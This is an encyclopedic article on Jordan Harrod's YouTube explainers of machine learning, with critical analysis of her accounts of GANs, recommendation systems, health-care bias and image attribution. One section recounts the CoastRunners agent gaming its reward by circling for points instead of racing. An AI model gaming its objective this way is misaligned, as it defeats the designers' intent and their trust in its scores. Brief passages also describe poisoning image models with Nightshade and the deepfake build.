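# Jordan Harrod's YouTube explainers of machine learning

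## The channel, its purpose and its intended viewers

Jordan Harrod is an American biomedical engineer who runs a YouTube channel about artificial intelligence (AI) for people without technical training. She started it in 2018, the year she graduated from Cornell University and began a doctorate in the Harvard-MIT program in Health Sciences and Technology. Most of its videos are short explanations of how something works. Her subjects have ranged from software that monitors students during online exams to deepfakes, in which machine learning makes a person appear to do or say something they never did.

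Machine learning was fairly new to Harrod herself. As an undergraduate, she spent a summer at Stanford University applying it to MRI reconstruction, the step that turns a scanner's raw signals into an image. She "didn't know anything about machine learning before that", she told MIT News for its August 2021 profile, *Jordan Harrod*. Someone at Cornell who worked on AI ethics also drew her into the field, she recalled in a March 2025 interview with the newsletter 6 'P's in AI Pods (*AISW #056*). She had already been asking how technology could help patients, and her doctoral research stayed in medicine. She used machine learning to develop new tools for brain stimulation, according to the biography published with the podcast episode *Jordan Harrod on being an AI researcher and educator* (2021). So when she explained a video feed or an exam monitor in those years, she did so as an outsider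 to the product who used machine learning in her own research.

### How the channel began

Harrod had posted weekly on an earlier YouTube channel for about three months and then quit, she said in an undated email interview with NameOfUser57, a contributor to Wikitubia, a fan-run encyclopedia of YouTube. She kept going with the second channel, but for roughly the first six months she "didn't really tell anyone" about it because she was afraid people would hate it.

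Harrod had two reasons for starting the channel. She told MIT News that she had not seen many people talking about AI and machine learning "in a casual way", so she decided to do it for fun. She had also found few educational resources that told an average person how people interact with algorithms. The second gap is arguably more important. A programmer who wanted to build a machine-learning system in 2018 could take many online courses, but someone whose exam, job application or news feed passes through such a system needs instead to know that the system is there and what it responds to.

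The channel's early name reflects its subject. AI4K12's *EverydAI*, an entry in the resource list of an American initiative for teaching AI in schools, gives the series' title as "everydAI" and quotes Harrod's description of it as a channel about "the ways we interact with artificial intelligence every day". The entry lists the audience as middle school through adult. A video for such a wide audience cannot assume that viewers know any programming or much mathematics.

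In the channel's "about" text, also undated, Harrod widened the subject to algorithms and other new technologies and added the phrase "for better or for worse". She named social media, education and the military as areas where people encounter these technologies.

Harrod also wanted to correct exaggerated claims that people had already heard. She gave MIT News the example of a small study in mice that headlines inflate until mind-reading technology seems real. She said viewers needed "reasonable expectations" about what exists and what they are likely to encounter, so that they could make informed decisions. She gave a similar reason for her work on science policy, which included co-founding the journal *MIT Science Policy Review*. Taxpayers fund most research, she said, but most of them do not know what is going on in it.

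### The case for AI literacy

In November 2019 Harrod made the general argument for AI literacy in a talk at TEDxBeaconStreet, a locally organised event under the TED name. The talk was called *AI Literacy, or Why Understanding AI Will Help You Every Day*. AI literacy means knowing enough about AI to recognise it, judge its claims and decide how to use it.

In its description of the talk, TED says that AI is entering people's lives and decisions, yet many people do not know where it is used or how it might affect them. TED compares AI literacy to computer literacy, which allowed the public to take part in society through the technology of its day. It argues that AI literacy is becoming necessary in the same way and calls it "the next wave of technological literacy".

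The comparison holds well for exclusion but less well for learning. People who could not use a computer found it harder to apply for jobs or deal with public offices, and people who do not understand automated decisions may likewise struggle to question them. But people using a word processor knew they were using it and got better with practice. Much of the AI that people met in 2019 worked out of sight, and scrolling through a feed for years teaches a person very little about how the feed is put together. Harrod made a related observation in 2025, when she told 6 'P's in AI Pods that her daily use included things such as mail flagging, which people do not necessarily think of as AI. If people do not come to understand AI by using it, someone has to explain it to them, which is a rather stronger argument for explainers than the analogy.

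A student who learns how an exam monitor works may still have no way to refuse it, and Harrod does not treat knowledge as a substitute for rules. In the same interview, she argued that people who object to AI-generated images over ownership would achieve more by pressing for policy than by shouting at individual users. But she also thought that people who ignore the technology altogether give up the chance to change it, because they cannot know what could be changed.

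Harrod also distinguishes AI literacy from enthusiasm for AI. She described research finding that people who know less about AI are more likely to use it, because they fall for the hype and a kind of magical thinking, and that they become more deliberate and critical as they learn. She remembered the abstract concluding that companies hoping to keep their customers should perhaps not demystify AI too much. She commented, "that's not great. But it's also true." Based on that research, a good explainer could well lead its viewers to use AI less.

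### Four basic terms

Recognising AI takes some vocabulary, and the term "AI" itself is only modest help. Harrod has remarked that it is so broad that it has "almost lost a lot of meaning" in popular discussion. Four narrower terms cover most of what her videos deal with:

- **Machine learning** is building a program by fitting it to examples instead of writing every rule by hand.
- **Training data** are the examples to which a machine-learning system is fitted.
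- A **neural network** is a machine-learning model made of layers of simple calculations. The calculations contain adjustable numbers, and training sets their values.
- A **recommendation algorithm** is a system that predicts what a user will watch, click or like, and ranks items accordingly.

The column of suggestions beside a YouTube video involves all four. In a simplified version, the training data are records of which videos the site offered to whom, and whether each person watched them. A neural network takes in numbers that describe a viewer and a video, passes them through its layers and estimates how likely the viewer is to watch. During training, a procedure compares each estimate with what the person did and slightly changes the network's adjustable numbers to make the next estimate more accurate. After many such corrections, the network can score videos the site has not yet offered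 to that viewer, and the recommendation algorithm puts those with the highest scores at the top of the column.

If the suggestions include pottery videos for people who watch bread-baking videos, that pattern came from the viewing records, and no engineer had to write a rule for it.

### From weekly videos to consulting

For its first few years the channel had a weekly schedule. Harrod promised a new video every Monday in its "about" text, and MIT News still described the videos as weekly in August 2021. When NameOfUser57 interviewed her, she had posted more than 130, about two and a half years of weekly videos. She said the hobby had become "a second job" and that she was hiring an editor. She expected to keep up the weekly videos until the end of her doctorate but did not plan to do YouTube full time. She also discussed that choice in *… like Jordan Harrod*, an episode of the podcast How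 To Make A Science Video.

By July 2023 she also had a following on Instagram and TikTok, according to Dropbox's *Jordan Harrod on using AI to do the work you don't want* (2023). ChatGPT had come out the previous November, and subjects she had been covering since 2018 were now ordinary news. In 2025, Harrod told 6 'P's in AI Pods that in about 2023 she had essentially stopped using AI for about six months because she didn't like the content she was making and was no longer sure the opinions in it were her own. She used the break to work out which problems she really had and what she thought about the tools before using them again.

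This was a break from using AI. She also "backed off of making content" and stopped working with her editor because the income no longer justified the cost, but she didn't say when. It would be a mistake to treat the two as a single absence from YouTube in 2023.

Her description of the TEDx talk also changed. In an August 2024 entry in her online portfolio, under the talk's title, Harrod (2024) wrote that the talk was about learning about new AI tools and "integrating AI tools into your business and personal life". TED's description has nothing about adopting tools, and in 2019 most viewers had no general-purpose AI assistant to adopt. The entry appears beside items on AI consulting for small businesses and reads like a summary for prospective clients.

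By March 2025, alongside her YouTube channel, Harrod was posting on TikTok and Instagram, writing a Substack newsletter, and advising startups, founders and small businesses on AI. She also offered individuals a "3-month AI rebrand", a shortened version of the process she had gone through during her 2023 break. At the end of each newsletter, she discloses how she used AI in it. Typically, she dictates her thoughts, has the AI model Claude turn the transcript into a first version, and then writes her own draft in a blank window beside it.

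At the time of the interview, Harrod was working with another YouTuber on a video about AI and the climate, which had come out as *Should I Feel Guilty Using AI?* by the time the newsletter published the conversation. She said the subject was difficult because AI companies do not release figures on their systems' environmental impact, so many studies have to estimate it from whatever information exists. Her early videos were for people who encountered AI without noticing it, while the question in this title is for viewers who know they are using AI and have chosen to.

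### Commercial interests

Harrod disclosed two interests in the March 2025 interview. She earns money as a consultant on adopting AI, and she gets early access to test versions of most of Google's Gemini models because she knows people at Google DeepMind, which develops them. She advertised her consulting services for 2025 in *Make AI Work for You*, where she named YouTube and the Gates Foundation among the organisations she had worked with. She added Google in a consulting profile from the same period.

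Google, which owns YouTube, has been Harrod's client and lets her try its models early. A viewer may reasonably want to know this before watching her explain how YouTube recommends videos or how Gemini compares with its rivals. She showed no sign of favouritism on 6 'P's in AI Pods. She called Gemini "a little bit wonky" while making the disclosure, and said she preferred Claude, which a competitor makes. However, one candid remark is weak evidence either way.

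As an AI consultant, Harrod does better when people feel that they need AI, but she says she often tells clients to use less of it. For example, she said she had proposed that a company with eight staff cut its AI tools from 30 to six. This is her own account of her work, and her advertisement has a different emphasis, promising a "smarter, more efficient workflow". Still, the advice is consistent with the sceptical view of AI literacy she expressed in the interview.

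### After the doctorate

When NameOfUser57 asked Harrod what would happen to the channel after her PhD, she replied that she had no idea. She has since finished the degree. The Harvard-MIT Program in Health Sciences and Technology announced her thesis defence for 28 April 2026 in a notice titled *Impact of Sleep-Related Factors in Alzheimer's Disease*, and Blodgett (2026) lists her among the new PhDs in a report on the program's 26 May graduation ceremony.

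The thesis is about how data can mislead. Large studies have linked sleep apnoea and sedatives to the risk of Alzheimer's disease. But these studies count diagnoses, and anything that changes how often people see a doctor can change their chance of being diagnosed, even if it doesn't affect the brain. In the hospital records Harrod analysed, patients who took benzodiazepines, a common class of sedative, appeared somewhat protected against an Alzheimer's diagnosis. Much of that apparent protection disappeared once she adjusted for how much healthcare they used.

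She has raised the same concern in her public work. Asked on 6 'P's in AI Pods what AI companies should disclose but currently do not, she chose their training data, saying that people need to know what goes into a system to understand what comes out.

Harrod also sells private advice sessions, at $350 for an hour or $140 for a half-hour. On her booking page, *1-on-1 AI Clarity Hour with Jordan*, she cites her new degree, "a PhD in medical AI", and her years of public education. The hour is for people who keep hearing about AI and nod along without feeling that they understand it. It includes an explanation "in plain language" of how AI works, which viewers of her channel get for free.

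## Choosing a subject and a format

Harrod tends to start with a product or news story that viewers have already come across, whereas a machine-learning course usually starts with data and models and covers products late, if at all. Her most-watched video is about software that monitors students taking exams at home.

### The exam-monitoring video

Companies were selling remote exam monitoring, which Americans call online proctoring, long before the pandemic. When campuses closed in 2020, universities had to examine students at home. SPARC, an organisation that promotes open education, described the software in *Higher Education Reckons With Concerns Over Online Proctoring and Harm to Students* (2021). The program films the student's surroundings, records the screen, tracks eye movements, physical behaviour and searches, and flags possible signs of cheating. Critics called the practice invasive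 and said its errors disproportionately hurt people of colour and students with disabilities.

Many students had an urgent reason to learn how AI proctors worked, because they could not easily refuse to be monitored and a false alarm might lead to an accusation of cheating. MIT News reported in August 2021 that many students had used Harrod's video to understand how AI proctors detect cheating. That knowledge helps students avoid false alarms, but it also helps those who cheat avoid detection. Harrod said she enjoyed reading comments from people who had become curious about uses of AI that were new to them.

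No transcript of the video appears to be public. The closest thing to an outline is Wayground's *Can AI Proctors Detect Online Exam Cheating?*, a seven-question quiz for university students about a video of that name. The quiz page doesn't name Harrod, but the title fits descriptions of her video. If it is hers, she seems to begin with the greater opportunity to cheat in online exams. She then covers the original systems, which connected each student to a remote human proctor, and automated features such as facial recognition for checking identity. Other questions are about how hard it is to train an algorithm to detect cheating, the risk that facial recognition will fail to identify students of colour, and the feeling of being constantly watched.

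Training a system to detect cheating is hard because the company needs recordings that someone has correctly labelled as cheating or honest work. Students who cheat without being caught don't get labelled as cheats, and a student who looks away from the screen may be reading hidden notes or just thinking.

Research supports the concern about race. Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues reported differences by race, skin tone and sex in *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022). They explained that the software often relies on facial detection and often flags a student when it cannot find a face. Detection is simpler than recognition because the program doesn't have to work out whose face it is. If detection fails, a student can come under suspicion without having done anything.

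One of the bluntest answers to the question in the title came from the industry. McFarland (2021) announced in *AI-only proctoring is risky and doesn’t work* that the proctoring company ProctorU was giving up monitoring by AI alone. McFarland wrote that AI "was never going to be an effective substitute for human monitoring" and that it was unrealistic to expect academics to review possible incidents effectively. ProctorU had a commercial reason to take this position, because it also sold live monitoring by trained people, but companies rarely announce that something they have been selling doesn't work.

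### Questions, concepts and recent papers

Most machine learning subjects don't have a worried audience, and Harrod has used several formats to interest people in them. *Enhancing Medical Technology With Artificial Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2022) lists "Can AI Recognize You From Your Walk?" and "Edge Computing, Explained" among Harrod's viral videos.

Viewers can understand the question of whether AI can identify people by their walk without knowing anything about AI, and they may find the idea slightly alarming. The "can AI do this?" format suits abilities that sound implausible. Its weakness is that the answer is often "sometimes". A system that identifies twenty volunteers in a corridor might fail in a crowded station, and a viewer who remembers only the "yes" will overestimate it. Similarly, an innocent student monitored by AI during an exam needs to know how often it wrongly accuses people,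 as well as whether it can catch cheats.

In "Edge Computing, Explained", Harrod starts from a term, edge computing, which means processing data on or near the device that collects it instead of sending it to a distant data centre. For example, a phone can recognise its owner's face without an internet connection. This kind of video helps people who have seen the phrase in an advertisement or a news story and want to know what it means. It is also the format closest to a syllabus, and someone who has never heard the phrase has little reason to click.

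Videos about recent research papers are quicker to make. Harrod told NameOfUser57 that they took her a few hours, though she gave no example. (Judging by her subscriber count, the interview probably dates from late 2020 or early 2021.) This lets her respond to an exaggerated headline while people are still talking about it. But a single paper can be wrong, and in a few hours she has little time to check it against the rest of the field.

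Harrod told 6 'P's in AI Pods that about once a month she posts a plea for journalists to link to the study they are covering, because they probably didn't represent it correctly. In her experience, they typically leave out details of the study's design. She mentioned a Microsoft study of critical thinking and AI use that measured critical thinking in a way she found "kind of weird".

### Series and long opinion videos

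Some subjects are too big for one video. Around the time of the NameOfUser57 interview, Harrod made a series on computational photography, in which software computes a picture from a camera's sensor data, often by combining several exposures. The second video was her recent favourite because it was fun to make. In a series she can build one explanation on another, but YouTube recommends individual videos, so someone may well watch the second without having seen the first.

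By March 2025 she had also made an opinion video of about 25 minutes on the complaint that AI is too "woke". She called it "kind of a rant" and remembered the title as something like "Is AI too woke?" There seems to be no public transcript of this one either, but she summarised her views for 6 'P's in AI Pods. She said people often misunderstand how training data affect a system and overlook the company's commercial interests and its wish to avoid legal trouble. She also argued that no system is free of bias: "You just get to choose what the bias is." She said that correcting a system biased against people of colour requires biasing it in the other direction.

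Harrod was using "bias" in the statistical sense of a systematic error in one direction, and her argument works better for some systems than for others. When someone asks a chatbot about a contested policy, there may be no neutral answer, so the developer does have to choose. But when exam-monitoring software fails to detect dark-skinned faces, there is a right answer, and its makers can reduce the error without missing anyone else's face.

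The length gives her time to discuss several causes of a problem. In the same interview, she said that real problems with AI often reflect the systems people already live in, which is "often very hard to convey in a TikTok". But 25 minutes is a lot to ask of someone who hasn't yet decided that the subject is important.

### The $100 deepfake of Tom Scott

Harrod's best-documented build project is a deepfake of the British YouTuber Tom Scott. The video, *Trying To Create an AI Tom Scott (on a $100 budget)*, came out on Scott's channel on 18 January 2021, according to the episode database TheTVDB.

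Scott asked for a cheap, complete replacement for himself, "an automated digital puppet", Halfacree reported in *Scientist Jordan Harrod Builds an "AI Tom Scott" Deepfake*. This was different from what film studios were already doing, which was putting one person's face on another's body. Harrod said some of Scott's viewers had become good at imitating his videos. He had posted so much free training data that it seemed inevitable one of them would try machine learning, so she decided to do it first.

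Harrod generated the puppet's script with GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, and imitated Scott's speech with the service Resemble.ai. For the face, she drew on papers about swapping and generating faces with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network produces fakes and another tries to detect them. Halfacree's subheading mistakenly credits GANs with everything, including the text. GPT-3 isn't a GAN and writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

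Halfacree found the result imperfect but "surprisingly convincing". Scott expected viewers to compare it unfavourably with the deepfakes in Star Wars, so he reminded them that one person had made it with $100 and no body or voice doubles. The $100 presumably didn't cover Harrod's time, and she had years of experience with machine learning, so an average viewer in 2021 could not have bought the same result for that price.

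A build project lets viewers see how good a fake is and where it fails. It is less good at explaining why, because they can watch Harrod put the pieces together without learning how any of the networks works.

Harrod also discussed the dangers of deepfakes as part of the collaboration, but published accounts give little detail. She did not share the specific tools because she didn't want to encourage imitators, and the video's description asked viewers not to try this at home. The precaution was only partial, because Scott linked to several of the sources and Halfacree's article names GPT-3 and Resemble.ai.

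In June 2022 Harrod told Mitchell that synthetic speech could be useful for dubbing, where a video deepfake could also match the speaker's lips to the new language. But she thought it was very easy to exploit, because people could readily find a system online without any real expertise. In March 2025 she told 6 'P's in AI Pods about a friend whose company had staff clone their voices to narrate presentations, which seemed to her "completely unnecessary" when they could simply talk.

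### Production and the choice of subjects

Harrod was releasing videos weekly while working on a doctorate. Larger projects could take her a few weeks, so the quicker formats probably helped her keep to the schedule.

At the time of the NameOfUser57 interview, she filmed with a Canon 90D and a wireless microphone system and edited in DaVinci Resolve or Adobe Premiere. Making the thumbnail took another 30 to 60 minutes. She had a template, so the hard part was usually deciding what the image should look like.

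She later worked with an editor, but by 2025 she was editing her own videos again, using an AI-powered program, Descript. She told 6 'P's in AI Pods that she doesn't enjoy editing, but that much of what she needed was straightforward.

Harrod is less willing to use AI for images and video. She tries to avoid it, partly because she doesn't think it's right to make them from other artists' work. She makes an exception for tools such as Adobe Firefly if the people whose work trained the system have agreed to this and receive some payment. She also thinks AI-generated video looks bad, calling it "shiny", and would rather pay for quality content.

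The Scott deepfake fits her rule about consent, at least for Scott, because he had asked for it. Her use of language models is harder to reconcile with the rule, since they too have learned from other people's work. She said that what matters in writing is how a person uses AI and whether they are capitalising on someone else's work and voice. That is unlikely to satisfy people who object to the training itself.

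In *The car crash 'dummy'* (2023), an episode of Scott's podcast Lateral, Harrod said her upload schedule had become increasingly inconsistent, partly because AI was growing so fast that she struggled to keep up. She found ChatGPT interesting, but it had also led her to look for subjects other than language models. This was reasonable, because a viewer in 2023 could find explanations of ChatGPT almost anywhere. But an unfamiliar subject takes more preparation, as Harrod knew from an early video on AI and the computer game DOTA 2, which she felt she hadn't understood well enough to discuss.

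### Why Harrod joined Nebula

Some subjects are risky on YouTube even for a presenter who understands them well. In October 2020 Harrod also began posting her videos on Nebula, a streaming service where subscribers paid $5 a month for access to everything. Nebula had no recommendation algorithm, and its founder presented the service as a way for creators to become independent of YouTube's.

In the BBC's *Why popular YouTubers are building their own sites*, published in March 2021, Harrod gave the example of a video about how algorithms moderate hate speech, which YouTube's own algorithms might flag as hate speech. This could easily happen, because a useful explanation would probably quote language that moderators look for, and an automated system may not distinguish a quotation from an attack. A restricted video is unlikely to recover the lost views.

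Her example was hypothetical, but something similar had recently happened to Lindsay Ellis, another Nebula creator, when YouTube's automatic systems mistakenly flagged a video about transphobia in popular culture. Harrod told NameOfUser57 that YouTube had "a hard needle to thread" in monitoring so much content without suppressing good work. But she said that educational videos were often taken down for covering topics such as the Second World War, and that YouTube should do more to support their makers.

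Nebula also helped with production and gave Harrod a second income. She estimated that it paid her about as much as the advertisements Google placed on her YouTube videos. But sponsorship of her YouTube videos paid far more than either, so she had a strong financial reason to stay on YouTube.

YouTube was also better suited to the people she most wanted to reach. Nebula had about 200,000 paying subscribers in early 2021. A student with an exam the next morning who wanted to know what the exam monitor would watch for was much more likely to find the free version on YouTube.

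## Explaining how a system works

No transcripts or detailed descriptions appear to be public for Harrod's videos on neural networks, recommendation algorithms or "How AI Learns to Cheat", so their opening examples, order of steps and analogies are unknown. According to AI4K12, her videos typically run five to ten minutes, which is roughly 750 to 1,500 words at an ordinary speaking pace. That is enough to explain one mechanism with an example, but not much mathematics. *Best AI Videos to Learn Artificial Intelligence*, an undated guide from the software company ScrumLaunch, recommends Harrod for what AI can do and what to worry about ethically, and channels such as 3Blue1Brown for the mathematics.

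Harrod has also explained AI on other people's programmes. In Science is Cool Unplugged's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Your Classroom with Jordan Harrod* (2023), she and a host talked to teachers about how AI is trained, how accurate it is and how it learns bias, but the published description doesn't include her explanations. The fullest explanations in her own words are in her March 2025 interview with 6 'P's in AI Pods. She answered from memory, without a script or diagrams, so these explanations may be worse than those in her videos. She mostly describes a system's effects on people correctly, but tends to leave out the detail someone would need to fix the system.

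### Recommendation and "cheating"

YouTube has said that its recommendations account for more viewing than channel subscriptions or search. The usual design has two stages, which the Google engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin described in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016). The first stage uses a viewer's history to pick a few hundred candidates from millions of videos. The second uses much more information about each candidate to score and sort them. Scoring every video this way would take too long for a page that has to load almost at once.

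There is no text of Harrod's own account to compare with this. Only videos selected in the first stage can get a score. A ten-minute video could leave out that stage and still be useful, but its viewers might think that every video on YouTube competes for a place on their screen.

The engineers designed the second stage to predict watch time rather than clicks, because ranking by clicks often promoted deceptive videos that people soon abandoned. Watch time is still a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the one that matters. It is imperfect because people sometimes finish videos they wish they hadn't started.

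Researchers often say that an AI system "cheats" when it does well on a proxy in a way its designers didn't intend. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes a program that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The program was rewarded for points, which the game gives for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

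It is unknown whether Harrod uses this example in "How AI Learns to Cheat", or even means cheating in this sense. The word is memorable but slightly misleading, because the program had no information that the goal was to win a race.

### Generative adversarial networks

In the interview, Harrod used GANs to explain why companies that license stock footage struggle to keep AI-generated clips out of their libraries. In a GAN, she said, one model generates content, starting from what is effectively white noise, and a second, "adversarial" model checks it against "the output that I'm expecting". The two go back and forth until the first model's output can fool the second.

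This is a good short description, and the mathematics behind it is only a little longer. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). Their generator, G, turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image, G(z). Their detector, D, which they called the discriminator, takes an image and gives it a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is real. Both networks train on one quantity:

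V(D, G) = E[ln D(x)] + E[ln(1 − D(G(z)))]

In this formula, x is a real image, ln is the natural logarithm and E means the average over many images. Training adjusts the detector to make V as high as possible and the generator to make it as low as possible.

If the detector gives a real image 0.9 and a fake 0.2, V is ln 0.9 + ln 0.8, or about -0.33, close to the perfect detector's score of 0. As the fakes improve, the detector becomes less able to distinguish them from real images. Once it can do no better than chance, it gives every image 0.5, and V falls to ln 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about -1.39.

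In theory, training ends at that point, so "fool" is slightly too strong. The detector is doing no better than a coin toss, rather than consistently rating the fakes as real. If it began giving fakes a score of 0.9, V would drop to about -2.41 and further training would correct the mistake.

Harrod's version also leaves out how the generator improves. The detector is a neural network too, so the training procedure can calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the detector's score, then adjust the generator's numbers to produce more convincing pixels. The generator learns much more from this than it would from a verdict of "real" or "fake". Without this explanation, a listener might imagine the generator making random changes until one works.

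That missing step matters for Harrod's comparison. She said that systems for identifying AI-generated content are "always kind of playing catch up" with the systems that produce it. This is often true, but a GAN is an odd example because its detector usually starts ahead. Goodfellow and colleagues found that early in training the detector could reject the fakes so confidently that the generator had little to learn from, so they changed the generator's objective.

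Outside a GAN, detectors fall behind because the people who build them can collect examples of a new generator's output only after a company releases the generator. The company doesn't normally train the generator against their detectors, though someone with access to a public detector can keep altering an image until it passes.

Detection in the real world doesn't have to end in guesswork either. A GAN's detector has only the image, while a stock library can ask a contributor for the original camera files, look for a watermark that the generator added, or check whether a new account has uploaded 4,000 clips in a week. Harrod's analogy makes companies' failure look more inevitable than she suggested at the end, when she said that although she sympathised with companies that were doing their best, many "could be trying much harder".

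### Spending as a proxy for need

Harrod's main example of bias was an algorithm that helped American health systems decide which patients should get extra care. She said "one of the big variables they used was health care spend". Spending reflects class and income as well as how sick someone is, so the system gave less help to people of colour and poor people.

Harrod remembered this as a Nature paper, but *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, came out in Science. She was right about the racial disparity. Among patients whose risk scores were just high enough for automatic enrolment in the extra-care programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The study mainly compared patients by race, so it is weaker evidence for what she said about poor people, although it does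 suggest poverty as one reason why equally sick patients might cost different amounts.

Her more important slip was to call spending one of the variables. The algorithm did use past costs as an input, but its output was a prediction of future costs.

Suppose two patients each have diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. The first sees specialists regularly and costs her insurer $12,000 a year. The second can't easily take time off work, misses appointments and costs $7,000. If nothing changes, a model that predicts spending well will score them at $12,000 and $7,000 for the following year. A hospital that offers extra care to everyone above $10,000 will accept the first patient and turn away the second, who is just as sick and arguably needs the help more.

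Both predictions in this example are correct. Removing spending from the inputs wouldn't solve the problem, because an algorithm trained to predict cost would use other signs that a patient will cost little, such as a short list of appointments. Someone who had heard only that spending was one of the variables might still suggest removing it. The real algorithm produced the disparity even though it didn't use race as an input.

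Taken literally, Harrod's remedy of biasing the system in the other direction might mean adding $5,000 to every Black patient's score. This would correct the average for the group, and if the second patient is Black, her score would rise to $12,000 and she would get the extra care. But it would also create new mistakes about individuals. A Black patient with one mild illness and a predicted cost of $6,000 would get the extra care, while a white patient with three serious illnesses and a predicted cost of $9,000 would not.

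Obermeyer and colleagues proposed predicting something other than cost, such as how many active chronic conditions a patient will have. The first two patients would then both score three, and the hospital would treat them alike without knowing their race. When the researchers trained versions of the algorithm on different targets, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in the version that predicted cost and 26.7% in the one that predicted chronic conditions. They then worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on a target that combined health and cost, which cut their measure of the bias by 84%.

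Harrod could reply that the new version, judged by spending, is biased in the other direction, since it will rank some Black patients above white patients who go on to cost more. That is true, and by the same standard the original was hardly biased, because Black and white patients with the same score had about the same costs. The original predicted costs fairly accurately, but cost was the wrong thing to predict. Harrod is closer to the truth when she says that developers can only choose what the bias is than when she describes the remedy, but in this case their real choice was what to predict.

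### Crediting the artists behind an image

Harrod told an interviewer that she thought artists should have the right to consent, credit and compensation when AI companies use their work, but she saw a technical difficulty. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E produces a picture, there isn't "a 1-to-1 link" between a piece of training data and how a particular pixel looks. She made a partial exception for requests for images in the style of a named artist, such as Degas.

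Most image generators of the time were diffusion models, which don't need a GAN's detector. The SciShow Tangents podcast episode *Machine Learning*, with Harrod as its guest, also discussed diffusion models and why image generators made mistakes with hands, feet and teeth. The episode notes don't record who explained what.

To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to a picture, have a neural network estimate the noise, and adjust the network's numbers to reduce its error. They repeat this with hundreds of millions of pictures or more. Every picture changes the same numbers, so nobody can find the part of the model that came from one painting. To make a new picture, the trained network starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, using all its numbers at every step.

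Harrod is right that credit can't be assigned pixel by pixel. But researchers can ask whether the model would still have produced this picture if a certain image had been missing from its training data. The most direct way to find out is to remove the image and retrain the model, but doing that for each of a billion images would take an impractical amount of computation, so researchers have looked for approximations.

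One approach is to make a trained model "unlearn" the picture it has just generated, then see which training images it now handles worse. Those images probably had the most influence on the picture. This was still slow, so in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025), Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues trained a search system to imitate the results. It can find influential images in a few seconds, even for Stable Diffusion, a large public model.

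This makes attribution more practical than Harrod's answer suggests, but it doesn't settle who should be paid. The method ranks images by their estimated influence on a picture. It doesn't divide the picture into shares, and an image can rank highly even if removing it alone would change very little, because the model has learned from thousands of others like it. A request for the style of Degas tells us whose work the user had in mind, but not which images shaped the result. (Degas died in 1917, so he would not be the most urgent case for compensation.)

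Sometimes a generated picture closely matches a single training image. For *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues generated 175 million pictures using captions from the images that appeared most often in Stable Diffusion's training data. About a hundred of the training images came back almost unchanged. This is a tiny number, and the researchers were searching where copies were most likely, but an artist who finds a copy of their work has a much simpler complaint than an artist whose work was one influence among millions.

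Harrod also treated payment as though it depended on attribution, but a company can pay artists when it adds their work to the training data, whatever the model later produces. She already prefers tools that pay contributors, such as Adobe Firefly. However, as her interviewer pointed out, Firefly's training data included images from another generator, Midjourney. Adobe could pay the people who uploaded those images, but that would not pay the artists whose work was used to train Midjourney.

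Some artists would rather stop companies from training on their work. The interviewer mentioned Nightshade, a tool that changes an image in ways that are hard for people to see but teach a model the wrong thing, such as that a dog is a cat. Harrod liked the idea but said she has to remind herself to ask how many people use it relative to the amount of training data.

That is a sensible question about how much artists' habits have changed, but the tool is more powerful than it implies. A model may have been trained on a billion images but only a few thousand of any one subject. Shan, Ding and colleagues, who developed Nightshade, reported that fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt what a version of Stable Diffusion produced for a particular prompt.

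### Labels for data and models

Harrod used ImageNet as her example when she called for companies to disclose their training data. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used to train and compare image-recognition systems. She said some of the labelling was done through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people earn a few cents per task. She added that these workers were largely in poor countries and that a Black person might end up labelled "gorilla". She argued that people who use a dataset should know about the culture and working conditions behind it.

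The first part is correct, and ImageNet's creators did use Mechanical Turk, but its workers were not mainly in poor countries. In a 2010 survey by Ipeirotis, 47% were in the United States and 34% in India. The "gorilla" label is probably misremembered from a different scandal. In 2015 Google Photos, an app that sorts people's pictures automatically, gave that label to a photograph of two Black people.

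ImageNet's offensive labels for people came from WordNet, an English dictionary database made at Princeton University. ImageNet's creators took their categories from WordNet and asked low-paid workers only whether each photograph matched a given category, so more pay or a different workforce would not have removed the offensive words. In 2019, the ImageNet team reviewed the 2,832 categories for people and judged 1,593 of them unsafe, including slurs.

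Harrod wanted something like "nutrition facts" for datasets and models, an idea she associated with Joy Buolamwini, who is known for her work on racial and gender bias in facial analysis. She also suggested Deborah Raji and perhaps Meredith Whittaker, but said she would have to look up the studies. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) lists Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, as first author and Raji among her eight co-authors, but not Buolamwini or Whittaker. The food-label analogy is more closely associated with *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (2018), by Holland, Hosny and colleagues.

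A dataset label describes what is in the data and where it came from, while a model card describes what a model is for and how well it works, ideally with separate results for different groups of people. A model card could show that a face detector fails more often on dark skin without explaining why. The dataset label might then show that the training data included few dark-skinned faces.

Harrod was more careful with this analogy than with the one about the GAN. She said that few shoppers read nutrition labels, and that those who do are usually on diets. Their equivalents in AI are the very small part of the population with a strong interest in AI ethics. She also said that OpenAI's model cards are too long and academic for most people, and that it would be hard to agree on what a simple label should include.

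A narrow system would be easier to explain on a label than a chatbot. A label for the health-care algorithm would need to start with the fact that the algorithm predicts cost. The label's most important readers would be the hospital managers deciding whether to use the algorithm, and they could see why predicting cost was a problem even if they had no interest in AI ethics.

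## How viewers, teachers and other science communicators responded

MIT News reported that Harrod had 70,000 subscribers in August 2021, about three years after she started the channel. The latest dated count, from February 2025, shows about 85,600 subscribers and 2.42 million views. An undated copy of her channel page, which is probably more recent, shows 88,800 subscribers.

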